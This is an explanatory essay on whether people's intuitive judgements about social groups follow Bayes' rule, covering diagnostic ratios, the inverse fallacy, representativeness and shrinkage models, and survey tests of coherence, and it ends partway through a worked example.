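# Do intuitive judgements about social groups approximate Bayesian reasoning?

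## What it means for a judgement about a group to follow Bayes' rule

People form expectations about strangers from the groups those strangers belong to. Someone who hears that a new neighbour is a nurse, a Norwegian or a retired soldier will usually have some idea of what the neighbour is like before they have spoken. Psychologists call the belief behind such an expectation a stereotype. Much of the research uses the word neutrally, for any belief about how common a trait is in a group, although in everyday speech it often implies that the belief is false or hostile.

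Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory that specifies how confident a person should be in a claim after taking a piece of evidence into account. A person's membership of a group is evidence about them, just as a reference letter or a test score is, so the rule applies to it. Researchers have compared people's quick judgements about groups with the rule since the 1970s. Some found that people follow it closely, while others found that people leave out one of its main inputs. Some of this conflict is real, but some arises because the researchers measured different judgements or counted different things as agreement with the rule.

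### A belief about a group and a judgement of one member

For a trait T and a group G, P(T|G), read "the probability of T given G", is the share of G's members who have T. A stereotype is a person's estimate of that share. Someone judging a particular nurse usually also knows other facts about her, such as how she talks, where she trained or what a colleague said about her. Researchers call these facts individuating information. If F stands for them, the quantity to judge is P(T|G and F), which can differ greatly from P(T|G).

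A dialogue in *The Psychology of Stereotyping* concerns a woman, Janice, who knows that most gay men are not effeminate but still tends to see each gay man she meets as effeminate. Her belief about the group may be sound, but she doesn't apply it to individuals. If she knows only that a man is gay, her confidence that he is effeminate should equal her estimate of the proportion of gay men who are. Surveys of what people believe about groups are therefore not enough to determine how those people will judge individuals.

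### The rule in two forms

In its probability form the rule for a group and a trait is:

P(T|G) = P(T) × P(G|T) / P(G)

P(T) is the share of the population that has the trait, P(G) is the share that belongs to the group, and P(G|T) is the share of people with the trait who belong to the group. When an observer wonders whether a stranger has T, P(T) is the prior, the probability before learning the stranger's group, and P(T|G) is the posterior, the probability after learning that the stranger belongs to G. P(T) and P(G) are also base rates, which measure how common the trait and the group are without using any information about the particular person.

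Suppose that group A makes up 10% of a population, and that 5% of A and 4% of everyone else have some trait. Among 10,000 people the counts are:

| | Have the trait | Lack the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 360 | 8,640 | 9,000 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,000 members of A, 95% lack the trait and 50 have it. Those 50 are about 12% of the 410 people who have the trait. The trait's frequency in the whole population is 4.1%, and A makes up 10% of the population, so Bayes' rule gives the trait's frequency within A as 0.041 × 0.122 / 0.10, or 5%, which matches the direct count of 50 in 1,000.

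Dividing the 5% by the 4.1% gives a diagnostic ratio, P(T|G)/P(T), of about 1.22, which expresses how much more common the trait is in the group than in the population as a whole. Group A also makes up 12.2% of the people with the trait and 10% of the population, and dividing these gives 1.22 again. The two ratios are equal for any group and any trait, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), this equality is equivalent to Bayes' rule. A ratio above 1 means that the trait is more common in the group, but most members may still lack it. Only 5% of A's members have the trait, so guessing that a random member has it would be wrong 19 times in 20.

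The other form of the rule uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule then becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a stranger has the trait, and the evidence is that the stranger belongs to A. About 12.2% of people with the trait are in A, against 9.9% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.23. Membership of A is therefore very weak evidence of the trait, raising the odds from roughly 1:23.4 to 1:19.

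The odds form is convenient when facts about the person arrive later. For example, if 80% of people with the trait and 20% of people without it pass a questionnaire, both inside and outside A, then passing has a likelihood ratio of 4. For a member of A, passing raises the odds of having the trait from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. For a non-member, it raises them from 1:24 to 4:24, or about 14%. Group membership therefore still makes a small difference after the questionnaire, but it would make none if the evidence settled whether the person has the trait.

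When the base rate is very low, even good evidence can leave a claim improbable. *Laplace's theories of cognitive illusions, heuristics, and biases* (Miller and Gelman, 2018) discusses an early example from a popular essay by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. An urn holds 999 black balls and one white. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it is white. He is nine times more likely to announce this if the ball is white than if it is black, so the odds that it is white rise from 1 to 999 to 9 to 999. The chance that he is telling the truth is still under 1%.

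Choosing a prior is harder for people than for an urn, where everyone agrees on it. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, argues that a person's prior need not equal any published base rate, because it should reflect everything the person knew before seeing the new evidence. He imagines a real woman of forty with a positive mammogram. If she knows that she has several risk factors for breast cancer, the rate for all women of forty is too low a prior for her, and no one can supply the rate for women exactly like her, because there are none. Similarly, a member of group A might also be a sixty-year-old, an accountant and a father, and each description has its own base rate. A researcher who marks an answer wrong because it departs from one stated base rate assumes that the participant took that figure as the prior and knew nothing else relevant.

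### Reading the probability backwards

P(T|G) and P(G|T) are easy to confuse. In the example, the chance that a member of A has the trait, P(T|G), is 5%, and the share of people with the trait who belong to A, P(G|T), is 12%. Someone who mistakes the second for the first would put the chance at more than twice its true value. The error grows with the size of the group. If A were 60% of the population and the two trait rates stayed the same, its members would make up 65% of the people with the trait. A newspaper could then truthfully report that most people with the trait are As, even though 95% of As lack it.

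In 2000, for example, people aged 75 or over accounted for 57% of American deaths, but only 8.2% of Americans that age died that year, according to figures used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nobody is likely to conclude from the first number that a 76-year-old American had a 57% chance of dying, since everyone knows plenty of living old people. People judging an unfamiliar group have no such experience to check their conclusion against.

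The mistake also turns up in experiments. In a medical problem that Mandel discusses, 1% of women of forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes out positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of those without. Given a positive result, the probability of cancer is 7.8%, but most of the physicians answered 70% to 80%. They may have simply repeated the 80%, which is the probability of a positive result given cancer. That fits their answers better than neglect of the base rate, since dropping the 1% and combining the other two figures would give 89%. Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, gave 45 participants a series of probability problems and found that the inverse probabilities predicted how far the answers strayed from Bayes' rule. The sample was small and the problems were puzzles, but the result suggests that some apparent indifference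 to base rates is confusion about which probability the question concerns.

People show the same confusion when they judge personality. Under Bayes' rule, P(T|G) and P(G|T) can be swapped without error when the trait and the category are equally common. The participants in *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* were trying to judge personality accurately, and they supplied their own base rates. They treated the two inverse probabilities as equal but not the two base rates, so their judgements were inconsistent with their own figures.

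### Coherence, accuracy and updating

Saying that someone's judgements follow Bayes' rule can mean at least three things. The person's estimates may be coherent, meaning consistent with one another under the rules of probability. They may be accurate, meaning close to the true figures. Or the person may update correctly, revising the estimates on new evidence by the amount the rule requires.

A person's judgements can be coherent, accurate or correctly updated without being all three, as two invented observers of group A illustrate. Ruth believes that A is 10% of the population, that 30% of A have the trait, that 6.6% of everybody has it, and that 45% of those who have it are in A. Allowing for rounding, her four figures satisfy Bayes' rule, so she is coherent, but her 30% is six times the true figure of 5%. When she meets a member of A who has passed the questionnaire, she raises her estimate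 for him from 30% to 63%. That is the right update from her starting point, but the correct answer is 17%. Tom knows that 5% of A have the trait, but he stays at 5% after hearing about the same questionnaire. He is accurate about the group but has failed to update. If he also believes that half of all people with the trait are in A, while knowing how common the trait and the group are, he is incoherent as well, even though his 5% is correct.

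Philosophers distinguish a norm of coherence from a norm of updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the first probabilism, which governs how degrees of belief fit together at one time, and the second conditionalization, which governs how they change when evidence comes in. Ruth's 30% violates neither norm. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading confidence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This dispute matters for stereotypes because someone with a badly mistaken belief about a group can reason from it without error.

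The tests are still related. True proportions always cohere, so a person who got every figure exactly right would be coherent. There is also a theorem that for any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set is closer to the truth, whatever the truth is. Suppose someone says that 75% of a group have a trait and 30% lack it. Changing the answers to 72.5% and 27.5% reduces the total squared error for every possible true share. This is a reason to fix incoherent beliefs, but the corrected beliefs may still be far from the truth, as in Ruth's case.

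Some evidence suggests that the two abilities go together in people as well. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, matched or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence. It is uncertain how much we can conclude from this, partly because the terms lack stable meanings. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond introduced the contrast between coherence and what he called correspondence, which is close to accuracy as the word is used here. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction*, shows that researchers have since extended both terms beyond their original meanings.

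Updating is the test that researchers least often run explicitly. In the mammography problem, participants receive all the numbers at once and give one answer, so the researcher never learns what they believed beforehand and cannot observe any change in belief. Mandel concludes that "statistical inference" would be a better label for such tasks than "Bayesian reasoning". He does not dispute the results, but he thinks they show how well people combine written statistics, which bears on coherence but leaves open what the same people would do on meeting somebody new.

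### What "approximately" can mean

No one expects people to produce 12.2% by instinct, so the practical question is whether they come close, which can mean several things. Learning that a stranger belongs to A should raise the estimated probability that he has the trait from 4.1% to 5%. An observer who goes from 4.1% to 40% would pass a test of direction but badly fail a test of size. If half of a sample says 1% and the other half says 9%, the average is exactly 5%, though every individual is wrong.

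In real data, judgements can follow Bayes' rule in one of these senses but not in another. Mandel describes an experiment he ran with J. J. Williams in which participants saw 20 patients one at a time and learned whether each carried a virus and whether he had an illness. Across 28 such problems, the true conditional probability ranged from 0 to 1. Participants overestimated the low probabilities and underestimated the high ones. Such errors can cancel out, so the average over all the problems might look very accurate even though the individual answers were systematically wrong. Another example is probability matching, in which people's pooled responses match the posterior although no single response does. If the evidence makes one answer 70% probable, people tend to give that answer about 70% of the time, even though always giving it would make them right most often.

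Psychologists who build Bayesian models of the mind generally accept that judgements won't fit them exactly. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a model can still be useful because researchers can measure departures from it. That is reasonable for a scientific tool, but it is less help to the people being judged. An employer who overrates half the applicants from a group and underrates the other half by the same amount misjudges every applicant, even though the average rating is correct.

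### From Lippmann to the adaptive accounts

Psychologists usually trace the idea of the stereotype to *Public Opinion* (1922), by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, and often cite him for the view that stereotypes are false, illogical and rigid. Newman (2009), in *Was Walter Lippmann Interested in Stereotyping?*, points out that the book is often cited but little read, that group stereotypes in today's sense are not central to it, and that Lippmann did not introduce the concept. Bottom and Kong (2012), in *The casual cruelty of our prejudices*, treat Lippmann's idea of the stereotype as part of a broader theory of how policy-makers go wrong, which he developed after wartime service in government. Lippmann did think that stereotypes distort judgement. A man who expects the people of some country to be cunning treats two dishonest ones as proof, and if he is set in his ways he explains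 away the honest ones. In Bayesian terms, this is a criticism of how people update their beliefs. But Lippmann also held that nobody could manage without such shortcuts, and that the world is regular enough to make them useful. Many later psychologists kept only the criticism, and some defined stereotypes as inaccurate or exaggerated, although whether they are is an empirical question.

Research on whether people follow Bayes' rule began outside the study of social groups. Laplace called probability theory "common sense reduced to a calculus" and also compared the mind's errors about chance to optical illusions, and psychologists later pursued these two ideas in turn. In the 1960s they found that people revise their beliefs in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but by too little, and called this conservatism. In the 1970s, the heuristics-and-biases programme of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky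 studied heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that use less information or computation than the full calculation. People in their experiments relied on a description of a person and gave little weight to base rates, which convinced many psychologists that intuition does not follow Bayes' rule at all.

In 1978, McCauley and Stitt proposed treating stereotypes as conditional probabilities that set one group apart from others, which made it possible to measure how well stereotypes fit Bayes' rule. A more favourable view of intuition in general returned from the late 1980s. Roger Shepard and John Anderson worked out the best possible solutions to problems that minds face, such as generalising from one object to another, and compared behaviour with those solutions. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that simple heuristics can predict well in environments that suit them. More recent "resource-rational"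 accounts also consider the time and memory that thinking requires, so a shortcut can be the best use of these limited resources even where it departs from Bayes' rule. Bayesian models have had most of their success with tasks that don't require anyone to state a probability, such as sorting objects into categories or identifying causes. Whether that success extends to judgements about social groups depends on which shortcuts people use for those judgements and what errors the shortcuts produce.

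## Theories of the shortcuts and the errors each one predicts

Theories of how people judge groups without doing the full Bayesian calculation fall into two families, which predict errors in opposite directions. According to the first, people think of whatever sets a group apart and overestimate how common it is in the group, which exaggerates the differences between groups. According to the second, people judge from a few remembered or imagined cases and hedge or blur what those cases show, which usually makes groups seem more alike than they are.

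### Representativeness

Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1972 that people often judge how probable something is by how representative it seems, meaning how well it matches a typical case. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who worries about discrimination. Most participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as a more probable description of her than "bank teller". The first description cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky argued that participants ranked it higher because Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

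In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman also defined a trait as representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a relevant comparison group. A representative trait can still be rare within the group. Red hair is representative of the Irish, although only about 10% of them have it.

The economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, built a model on this definition. They assume that a person has the true figures somewhere in memory but retrieves them unevenly. Someone who wonders what hair colours the Irish have thinks first of the colour that distinguishes them, and this pulls the whole estimate towards it. The representativeness of a trait t for a group G, against a comparison group −G, is:

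R(t) = P(t|G) / P(t|−G)

The believed share of the group with the trait is its true share multiplied by a weight that rises with R, and then rescaled so that all the shares add up to 1. The paper considers several weights, and the most convenient is R raised to a power θ (theta):

believed P(t|G) = P(t|G) × R(t)^θ / Σ P(s|G) × R(s)^θ

The denominator sums over every trait s that a member could have instead, such as every hair colour. When θ is zero, the person believes the truth. The larger θ is, the more probability the person shifts from other traits to the distinctive ones. If the comparison group is the whole population, R is the diagnostic ratio.

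R is useful for inferring a person's group from a trait, because it measures how strongly the trait points to the group. Someone who meets a pensioner on a plane and wonders whether she comes from Florida should use this kind of ratio. It is an error, however, to let R affect an estimate of how many Floridians are pensioners. Bordalo and colleagues distinguish this error from reversing the conditional probability. Very few of the world's red-haired people are Irish, so someone who mistook that share for the share of Irish people with red hair would guess too low.

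Bordalo and colleagues use the stereotype that Floridians are old as an example. The first two columns of figures below are the 2010 census shares they use, and the rest are calculated from the formula. The two values of θ illustrate weak and strong distortion and are not estimates from data.

| Age | Florida | United States | R | Believed share, θ = 1 | Believed share, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
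| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 9.7% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 21.7% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 51.6% |

With θ at 1, multiplying each Florida share by its R gives 21.4, 29.9, 27.6 and 23.1. These add up to 102.0, so the estimate for the oldest bracket is 23.1 divided by 102.0, or 22.6%, which is about five points too high. With θ at 5, the weight on the oldest bracket is 1.33 to the fifth power, or about 4.1, while the weight on the youngest is below 0.6. The person then believes that most Floridians are 65 or over, although the largest bracket is 20 to 44.

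### What representativeness predicts

The model mainly predicts that people exaggerate real differences. Someone with θ = 1 who compares the United States with Florida would estimate the US share of older people at 9.7%, when the true figure is 13.1%. They would believe the gap between the two places is 12.9 percentage points, three times the true gap of 4.3. In the earlier example, where 5% of group A and 4% of everyone else have a trait, the same person would believe the shares are 6.2% and 3.2%.

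The direction of the believed difference is always right, which is why Bordalo and colleagues say that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". If two groups have identical distributions, every R is 1 and the person's beliefs about both are correct. The model therefore can't explain a stereotype that has no real difference behind it. If such a stereotype were widespread, it would need another cause, such as prejudice or false reports.

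Exaggeration can distort people's estimates of a group's spread as well as its average. If a group has more people at both extremes than the comparison group does, people overestimate how common both extremes are. On this account, Americans may see immigrants as either unskilled or highly skilled while getting their average skill right. Another example is mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. In 2013 men averaged 531 and women 499 out of 800, and the two distributions overlapped heavily, but men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. Someone who thinks of the top scorers would exaggerate the difference between ordinary men and women.

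The same mechanism can produce neglect of base rates. Suppose that 5% of people have a disease, and that a test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. A person who tests positive has a 49% chance of being sick. Sickness distinguishes people who test positive from the rest, so the model predicts that people will give a higher figure. Ignoring the base rate altogether would have a different effect. A person who did so would conclude from a negative result that the chance of being healthy was about 90%, which is lower than the 95% chance before the test. In the representativeness model, people never revise their beliefs in the wrong direction. Bordalo and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested which prediction is right.

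Bordalo and colleagues also hold that stereotypes mislead most when groups are similar. If traits rank in the same order of frequency in both groups, the groups share a most common trait. But the trait most representative of one group is the least representative of the other, so the shared trait can be the most distinctive one for at most one group. The other is stereotyped by a trait that most of its members, or at least the largest share of them, lack. Their example is a 2012 Gallup poll on human origins. Creationism was the most distinctive belief of Republicans (58% held it, against 41% of Democrats), and evolution without God's involvement was the most distinctive belief of Democrats (19%, against 5% of Republicans). The creationist stereotype fits most Republicans, but more than twice as many Democrats were creationists as believed in unguided evolution.

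How far this generalises depends on how much people fail to recall. In one version of the model, they recall only the most representative trait, so even a slight difference between groups can cause a gross error. Americans spend about 6% of the year on holiday and Europeans about 10%, and a person who recalled only what sets Europeans apart would picture them as always on holiday. In the version with θ, a slight difference causes only a slight distortion, as with the 6.2% for group A. Large differences can cause much greater distortion. With θ at 1, the judged chance of disease after a positive test rises from 49% to over 99%. So when groups are similar, the most distinctive trait is likely to be uncommon, but the estimates are not always least accurate in those cases.

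The model's most unusual prediction is that beliefs about a group change when people compare it with a different one. The Irish stand out for red hair when compared with other Europeans. The Scots have about as much red hair but fewer Catholics, so the Irish should seem Catholic when compared with them. Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea with cartoon children in coloured T-shirts. Participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 girls, 13 in purple and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. For some participants, the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers. For others, the boys wore blue instead of green, which made green distinctive of the girls. The experimenters varied which colours they used for each role.

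In a study of 301 participants, 35% picked the less common colour as the group's most common when it was not distinctive, compared with 46% in a second condition where it was. Participants saw one more shirt of the common colour than of the other. On average, those in the first condition thought they had seen 0.54 more, and those in the second thought they had seen 0.72 fewer. The effect appeared in five of six samples across this and similar designs.

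This is good evidence that the comparison group matters, because nothing else about the girls changed. But the estimates moved by little more than one shirt. No boy wore green in the second condition, so R for green was infinite, and the formula with θ predicts that everyone would believe all the girls wore green. The participants were also recalling a picture they had just seen, which is very different from holding a belief about the Irish. Surveys of what Americans believe about each party's voters offer a test on real groups. The comparison group is obvious in that case, but for many groups it isn't, and a researcher who chose the comparison group after seeing the beliefs could make the model fit many of them.

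### When ignoring information reduces error

Research on representativeness mostly asks whether judgements lean in a particular direction. The other family of theories is concerned with the total size of the error, which also depends on how widely estimates scatter. Imagine many observers who each meet a few members of a group and estimate how common a trait is. Bias is the distance between the average of their estimates and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from their own average. The two combine simply:

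expected squared error = bias² + variance

An unbiased method can therefore be worse than a biased one if its estimates vary enough. For example, suppose that 25% of one group and 35% of another have a trait, and that each observer has met four people from each group. Observers who use the proportion they saw in each group are right on average, but their estimates vary a lot because they have seen so few people, and their expected squared error is 0.052. If they instead ignore the groups and use one proportion for all eight people, their average estimate is 30%, which is wrong by five points for both groups, but their expected squared error falls to 0.028. Ignoring the groups is more accurate until the observers have met about 40 people from each. With a hundred from each, using separate proportions is clearly more accurate.

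Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, call cases like this less-is-more effects. They argue that ignoring information can make judgements more accurate as well as save effort. Whether accuracy improves depends on the environment. They use the term ecological rationality for the study of which strategies succeed in which environments, and why. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), they reject the traditional view of heuristics as second-best methods that trade accuracy for ease.

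Their point undermines a common argument from psychology to policy, which *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* describes and disputes: intuitions are systematically biased, people can hardly unlearn the biases, the biases reduce their wealth, health or happiness, and so governments should nudge people towards better choices. An experiment that demonstrates a bias doesn't show that the bias leaves people worse off, since the method without the bias might have produced larger errors.

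Despite less-is-more effects, no method has a lower expected squared error across a set of groups than Bayes' rule with the right prior, meaning one that matches the distribution of the groups' true rates. In the example, a Bayesian observer would rely mostly on the combined proportion after meeting four people from each group and mostly on the separate proportions after meeting a hundred. Ignoring the groups is more accurate than taking each small sample at face value, but that is a much weaker method than Bayes' rule. A simple rule is useful because it can come close to the Bayesian answer when nobody knows the right prior or has time for the calculation.

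### The rule of succession

The simplest example of a biased estimate that often does better than the raw proportion comes from Laplace. If a trait turned up K times among N people, his rule of succession puts its frequency in the population they came from at:

(K + 1) / (N + 2)

This is the same as adding two imaginary people to the sample, one with the trait and one without. It follows from Bayes' rule if every frequency from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand and nothing else is known. Costello (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, confirms it by simulation. A program picks a true frequency at random, draws a sample, repeats this 10,000 times, and then averages the true frequencies behind all the samples with the same count. For samples of four the results are:

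| People with the trait, out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Rule of succession | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |

The rule pulls every estimate towards 50%. This is a form of shrinkage, which means moving an estimate based on limited data towards a prior expectation or the middle of the scale. The pull weakens as the sample grows. If a quarter of the people seen have the trait, the estimate is 33% for a sample of four, 30% for eight and 28% for sixteen.

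Suppose the true frequency is 30%. The raw proportion has no bias, and its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 4, so its expected squared error is about 0.053. The rule of succession gives 36.7% on average. Its squared bias is 0.004 and its variance is 0.023, so its expected squared error is 0.028, about half as much. The typical error, which is the square root of the expected squared error, falls from 23 percentage points to 17.

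If the true frequency is 5%, the result reverses. Most observers who meet four people see nobody with the trait and guess 0%, which is nearly right. The expected squared error of the raw proportion is only 0.012. The rule gives 20% on average, four times the truth, and its expected squared error is again 0.028. For samples of four, the rule's error is the same whatever the true frequency, because changes in squared bias and variance offset each other. The raw proportion therefore does better only when fewer than about 13% or more than about 87% of people have the trait.

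Many of the most harmful stereotypes concern traits in that lower range, such as serious crime or terrorism. Someone who applied the rule to these traits would greatly overestimate how common they are in every group. Costello is explicit that the rule applies only when the sample is all the evidence there is, so this error doesn't make the rule wrong. People usually know that few people of any kind commit serious crimes. An observer who already expected a frequency of 4%, with the weight of 25 people, and then saw one case in a sample of four would estimate 2 in 29, or about 7%, where the rule of succession gives 33%. Shrinkage helps when it moves the estimate towards a sensible expectation, and 50% is sensible only for somebody who knows nothing about the trait.

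### Small samples and noisy memories

Nobody consciously adds two imaginary people to a sample, so these theories must also explain how the mind could arrive at such estimates. One proposal is that it uses sampling. *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* (2017) starts from the fact that a complex problem allows too many hypotheses for anyone to weigh them all exactly. People could instead draw a few hypotheses or examples at random, with probable ones coming up more often, and judge from those.

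Recalling more examples tends to make a judgement more accurate, but each example adds less than the one before. For a trait with a frequency of 30%, the expected squared error of the raw proportion is 0.21 with one example, 0.053 with four and 0.013 with sixteen. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes more than 25,000 cases to be nearly certain of estimating a probability to within two percentage points. On the resource-rational view, which weighs accuracy against the time and memory used, a judgement from four examples may be the right one to make when the stakes are low, even though it is often far from the true frequency. People do seem to respond to stakes. In experiments on probability matching, they choose the more likely answer more consistently when the rewards are larger, as they would if they drew more samples.

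Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, add that people correct for having so few samples. A villager who has seen one throw at a coconut, which hit it and knocked it off its stick, would be foolish to conclude that every throw will do the same. In their model people combine N samples with a generic prior, which amounts to adding β imaginary cases on each side. The average estimate is:

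N/(N + 2β) × P + β/(N + 2β)

P is the probability that an unlimited number of samples would give. When β is 1, this is the average that the rule of succession gives. After the single throw, the villager puts the chance of a hit at 2/3, the chance of a hit that knocks the coconut off at 2/3, and the chance of a hit that leaves it standing at 1/3. These figures are incoherent, because the last two should add up to the first. Zhu and colleagues consider this incoherence acceptable because each estimate is more accurate on average than one based on the raw proportion, as long as the prior is roughly right.

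Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain the same pull towards 50% without any correction. In their theory, "probability theory plus noise", a person estimates how common something is by counting cases in memory, but has a small chance d of misreading each one. Among the share P of cases that have the trait, a proportion 1 − d are read correctly, and among the rest a proportion d are wrongly counted as having it. The average estimate is therefore:

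P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

If a person randomly misreads one case in ten, they will on average estimate a true rate of 5% as 14% and a true rate of 95% as 86%, while 50% stays at 50%. Random errors raise estimates of rare traits because more people lack the trait than have it, so more are wrongly counted as having it than as lacking it. The reverse happens with common traits.

Costello and Watts tested the theory with sums in which the noise should cancel. For any two events, the probability of the first plus that of the second must equal the probability of both plus that of at least one. In 83 people's estimates for pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold", the two sides differed by only 0.66 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet in 49% of cases the same people rated two kinds of weather together as more likely than one of them alone, which is the error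 people make in the Linda problem. The errors would be very unlikely to cancel this closely if people judged each probability by an unrelated heuristic.

The individual differences varied widely around that average, however, with a standard deviation of 27 points. In a second experiment, with 66 people, the same sum was off by −3.90 and a similar one by +3.82. Costello and Watts stress that the two deviations average almost exactly zero, but each is more than three standard errors from zero if the answers are treated as independent. They later allowed for extra noise in judgements about combinations of events, which accounts for such deviations but also lets the theory fit a wider range of results.

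They also argue that representativeness can't be the whole explanation of the Linda error. People make the error when they bet on future events, and when they judge imaginary aliens, of which they have no typical example in mind. More than 80% made it in some of the original tests, but the rate falls to between 10% and 50% in experiments that rule out misunderstandings. Noise in people's estimates could produce rates up to 50%, because two nearly equal estimates will often come out in the wrong order. In the second weather experiment, people whose other answers were noisier made the error more often. This evidence weakens representativeness as an account of Linda, but it has less force against the model of Bordalo and colleagues, which concerns what people recall about a known group in contrast to another.

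The noise theory and the Bayesian sampler predict the same average estimate for a single event whenever d equals β/(N + 2β). For instance, four samples with β at 1 give the same average as a memory that misreads one case in six. We therefore can't tell from an average that leans towards 50% whether someone is sensibly cautious or forgetful. The spread of a person's repeated answers may be more informative. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* uses this spread to estimate how many examples people draw, which the success of both theories depends on. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that repeated answers should vary most near the middle of the scale under the sampler, whereas the original noise theory predicts the same variance everywhere.

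The theories also differ on conditional probabilities such as P(T|G). Costello and Watts say that their first results do not show that people follow Bayes' theorem for these. In their later work, a person can misread who belongs to the group as well as who has the trait. This matters most for small groups. If group A is 10% of the population and the person misreads one case in ten, half of the people remembered as members of A are not members. The average estimates would be 13.6% for A and 13.2% for everyone else, so the true one-point difference shrinks to 0.4 points. In the sampler, people consider only actual members of the group, and the same amount of shrinkage leaves estimates of 14.0% and 13.2%. Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments on conditional probabilities and found that the sampler predicted the average judgements better, although their events were again kinds of weather.

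Some departures from Bayes' rule do not look like noise. In *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, Douven (2019) reviews an experiment he and Schupbach ran with two urns, one containing mostly black balls and the other mostly white. Participants saw ten balls drawn from one of the urns. After each draw, they rated how well each urn explained the results so far and how likely it was that the balls came from the first urn. Their explanation ratings helped predict their probability judgements even after controlling for the correct probabilities. Misremembering would not produce this pattern, and Douven argues that the noise theory can't explain it.

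He nevertheless defends the habit. In simulations, rules that give extra credit to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence tend to reach the truth faster than Bayes' rule, but Bayes' rule is somewhat more accurate on average. Neither is best everywhere, because the importance of speed depends on the situation. For judgements of people, this defence holds only if acting quickly is worth the additional mistakes, and the person judging and the person being judged may well disagree about whether it is.

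### Exaggerated or compressed differences

Although many details separate these accounts, the two families make opposite predictions about the gap between groups. Shrinkage moves both estimates towards the same point and so brings them closer together, while representativeness pushes them apart. The Florida example shows what a survey would have to ask:

| | Florida, 65 and over | United States, 65 and over | Gap |
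|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 17.4% | 13.1% | 4.3 points |
| Representativeness, θ = 1 | 22.6% | 9.7% | 12.9 points |
| Noise, one case in ten misread | 23.9% | 20.5% | 3.4 points |

Asking only about Florida would barely distinguish the two theories, because both predict an overestimate of about the same size. Asking about the whole country separates them, since noise should raise that estimate and representativeness should lower it. Changing the comparison group, as in the T-shirt experiment, also separates them, because noise alone would not make beliefs about the girls depend on what the boys are wearing. In the condition where no colour was distinctive, though, participants thought that the two colours differed by 0.54 shirts when the true difference was one, an error in the direction that the noise theory predicts.

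The contrast has an exception, because shrinkage reliably brings estimates for two groups closer together only when it is equally strong for both. It is stronger for the group whose members a person has seen fewer of. If an observer has met sixteen people from one group and four from another, and a quarter of each had some trait, the rule of succession gives 28% for the first group and 33% for the second. This difference comes entirely from the sample sizes. Exaggeration is therefore evidence for representativeness only if respondents know both groups about equally well.

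These predictions also concern averages over many people. Someone who has met four members of each of two identical groups will often have seen quite different proportions of a trait, and may believe in a large difference that doesn't exist. Shrinkage would reduce this false difference without removing it. Across many observers, the errors run in both directions and cancel, so the average answer in a survey could show no difference between the groups even though nearly every respondent sees one.

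The same person can make both kinds of error. Misreading one case in ten narrows the gap between two groups by a fifth, and mild representativeness that widened the narrowed gap by a quarter would restore it exactly. Such a person would estimate that people aged 65 and over make up about 24% of Florida's population and 20% of the whole country's. The gap of 4.3 points would be correct, but both estimates would be about seven points too high.

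## Surveys that test whether people's estimates fit together

Bayes' rule gives the share of a group that has a trait in terms of three other figures, and a researcher can ask people to estimate all four. If their estimates satisfy the rule, their beliefs about the group are coherent. The researcher doesn't need the true figures, so the test works even for traits that nobody has measured, such as industriousness.

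McCauley and Stitt used this method in their 1978 survey about Germans. For each trait, they asked what percentage:

- of Germans have it, P(T|G)
- of all the world's people have it, P(T)
- of the people who have it are German, P(G|T)
- of the world's people are German, P(G)

They then computed the first figure from the other three and compared it with the respondents' own answer. Solanki and Cesario (2024), who repeated the survey in *Stereotypes as Bayesian Judgements of Social Groups*, illustrate the calculation with someone whose answers for industriousness are 80%, 45%, 60% and 30%:

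computed P(T|G) = 45 × 60 / 30 = 90

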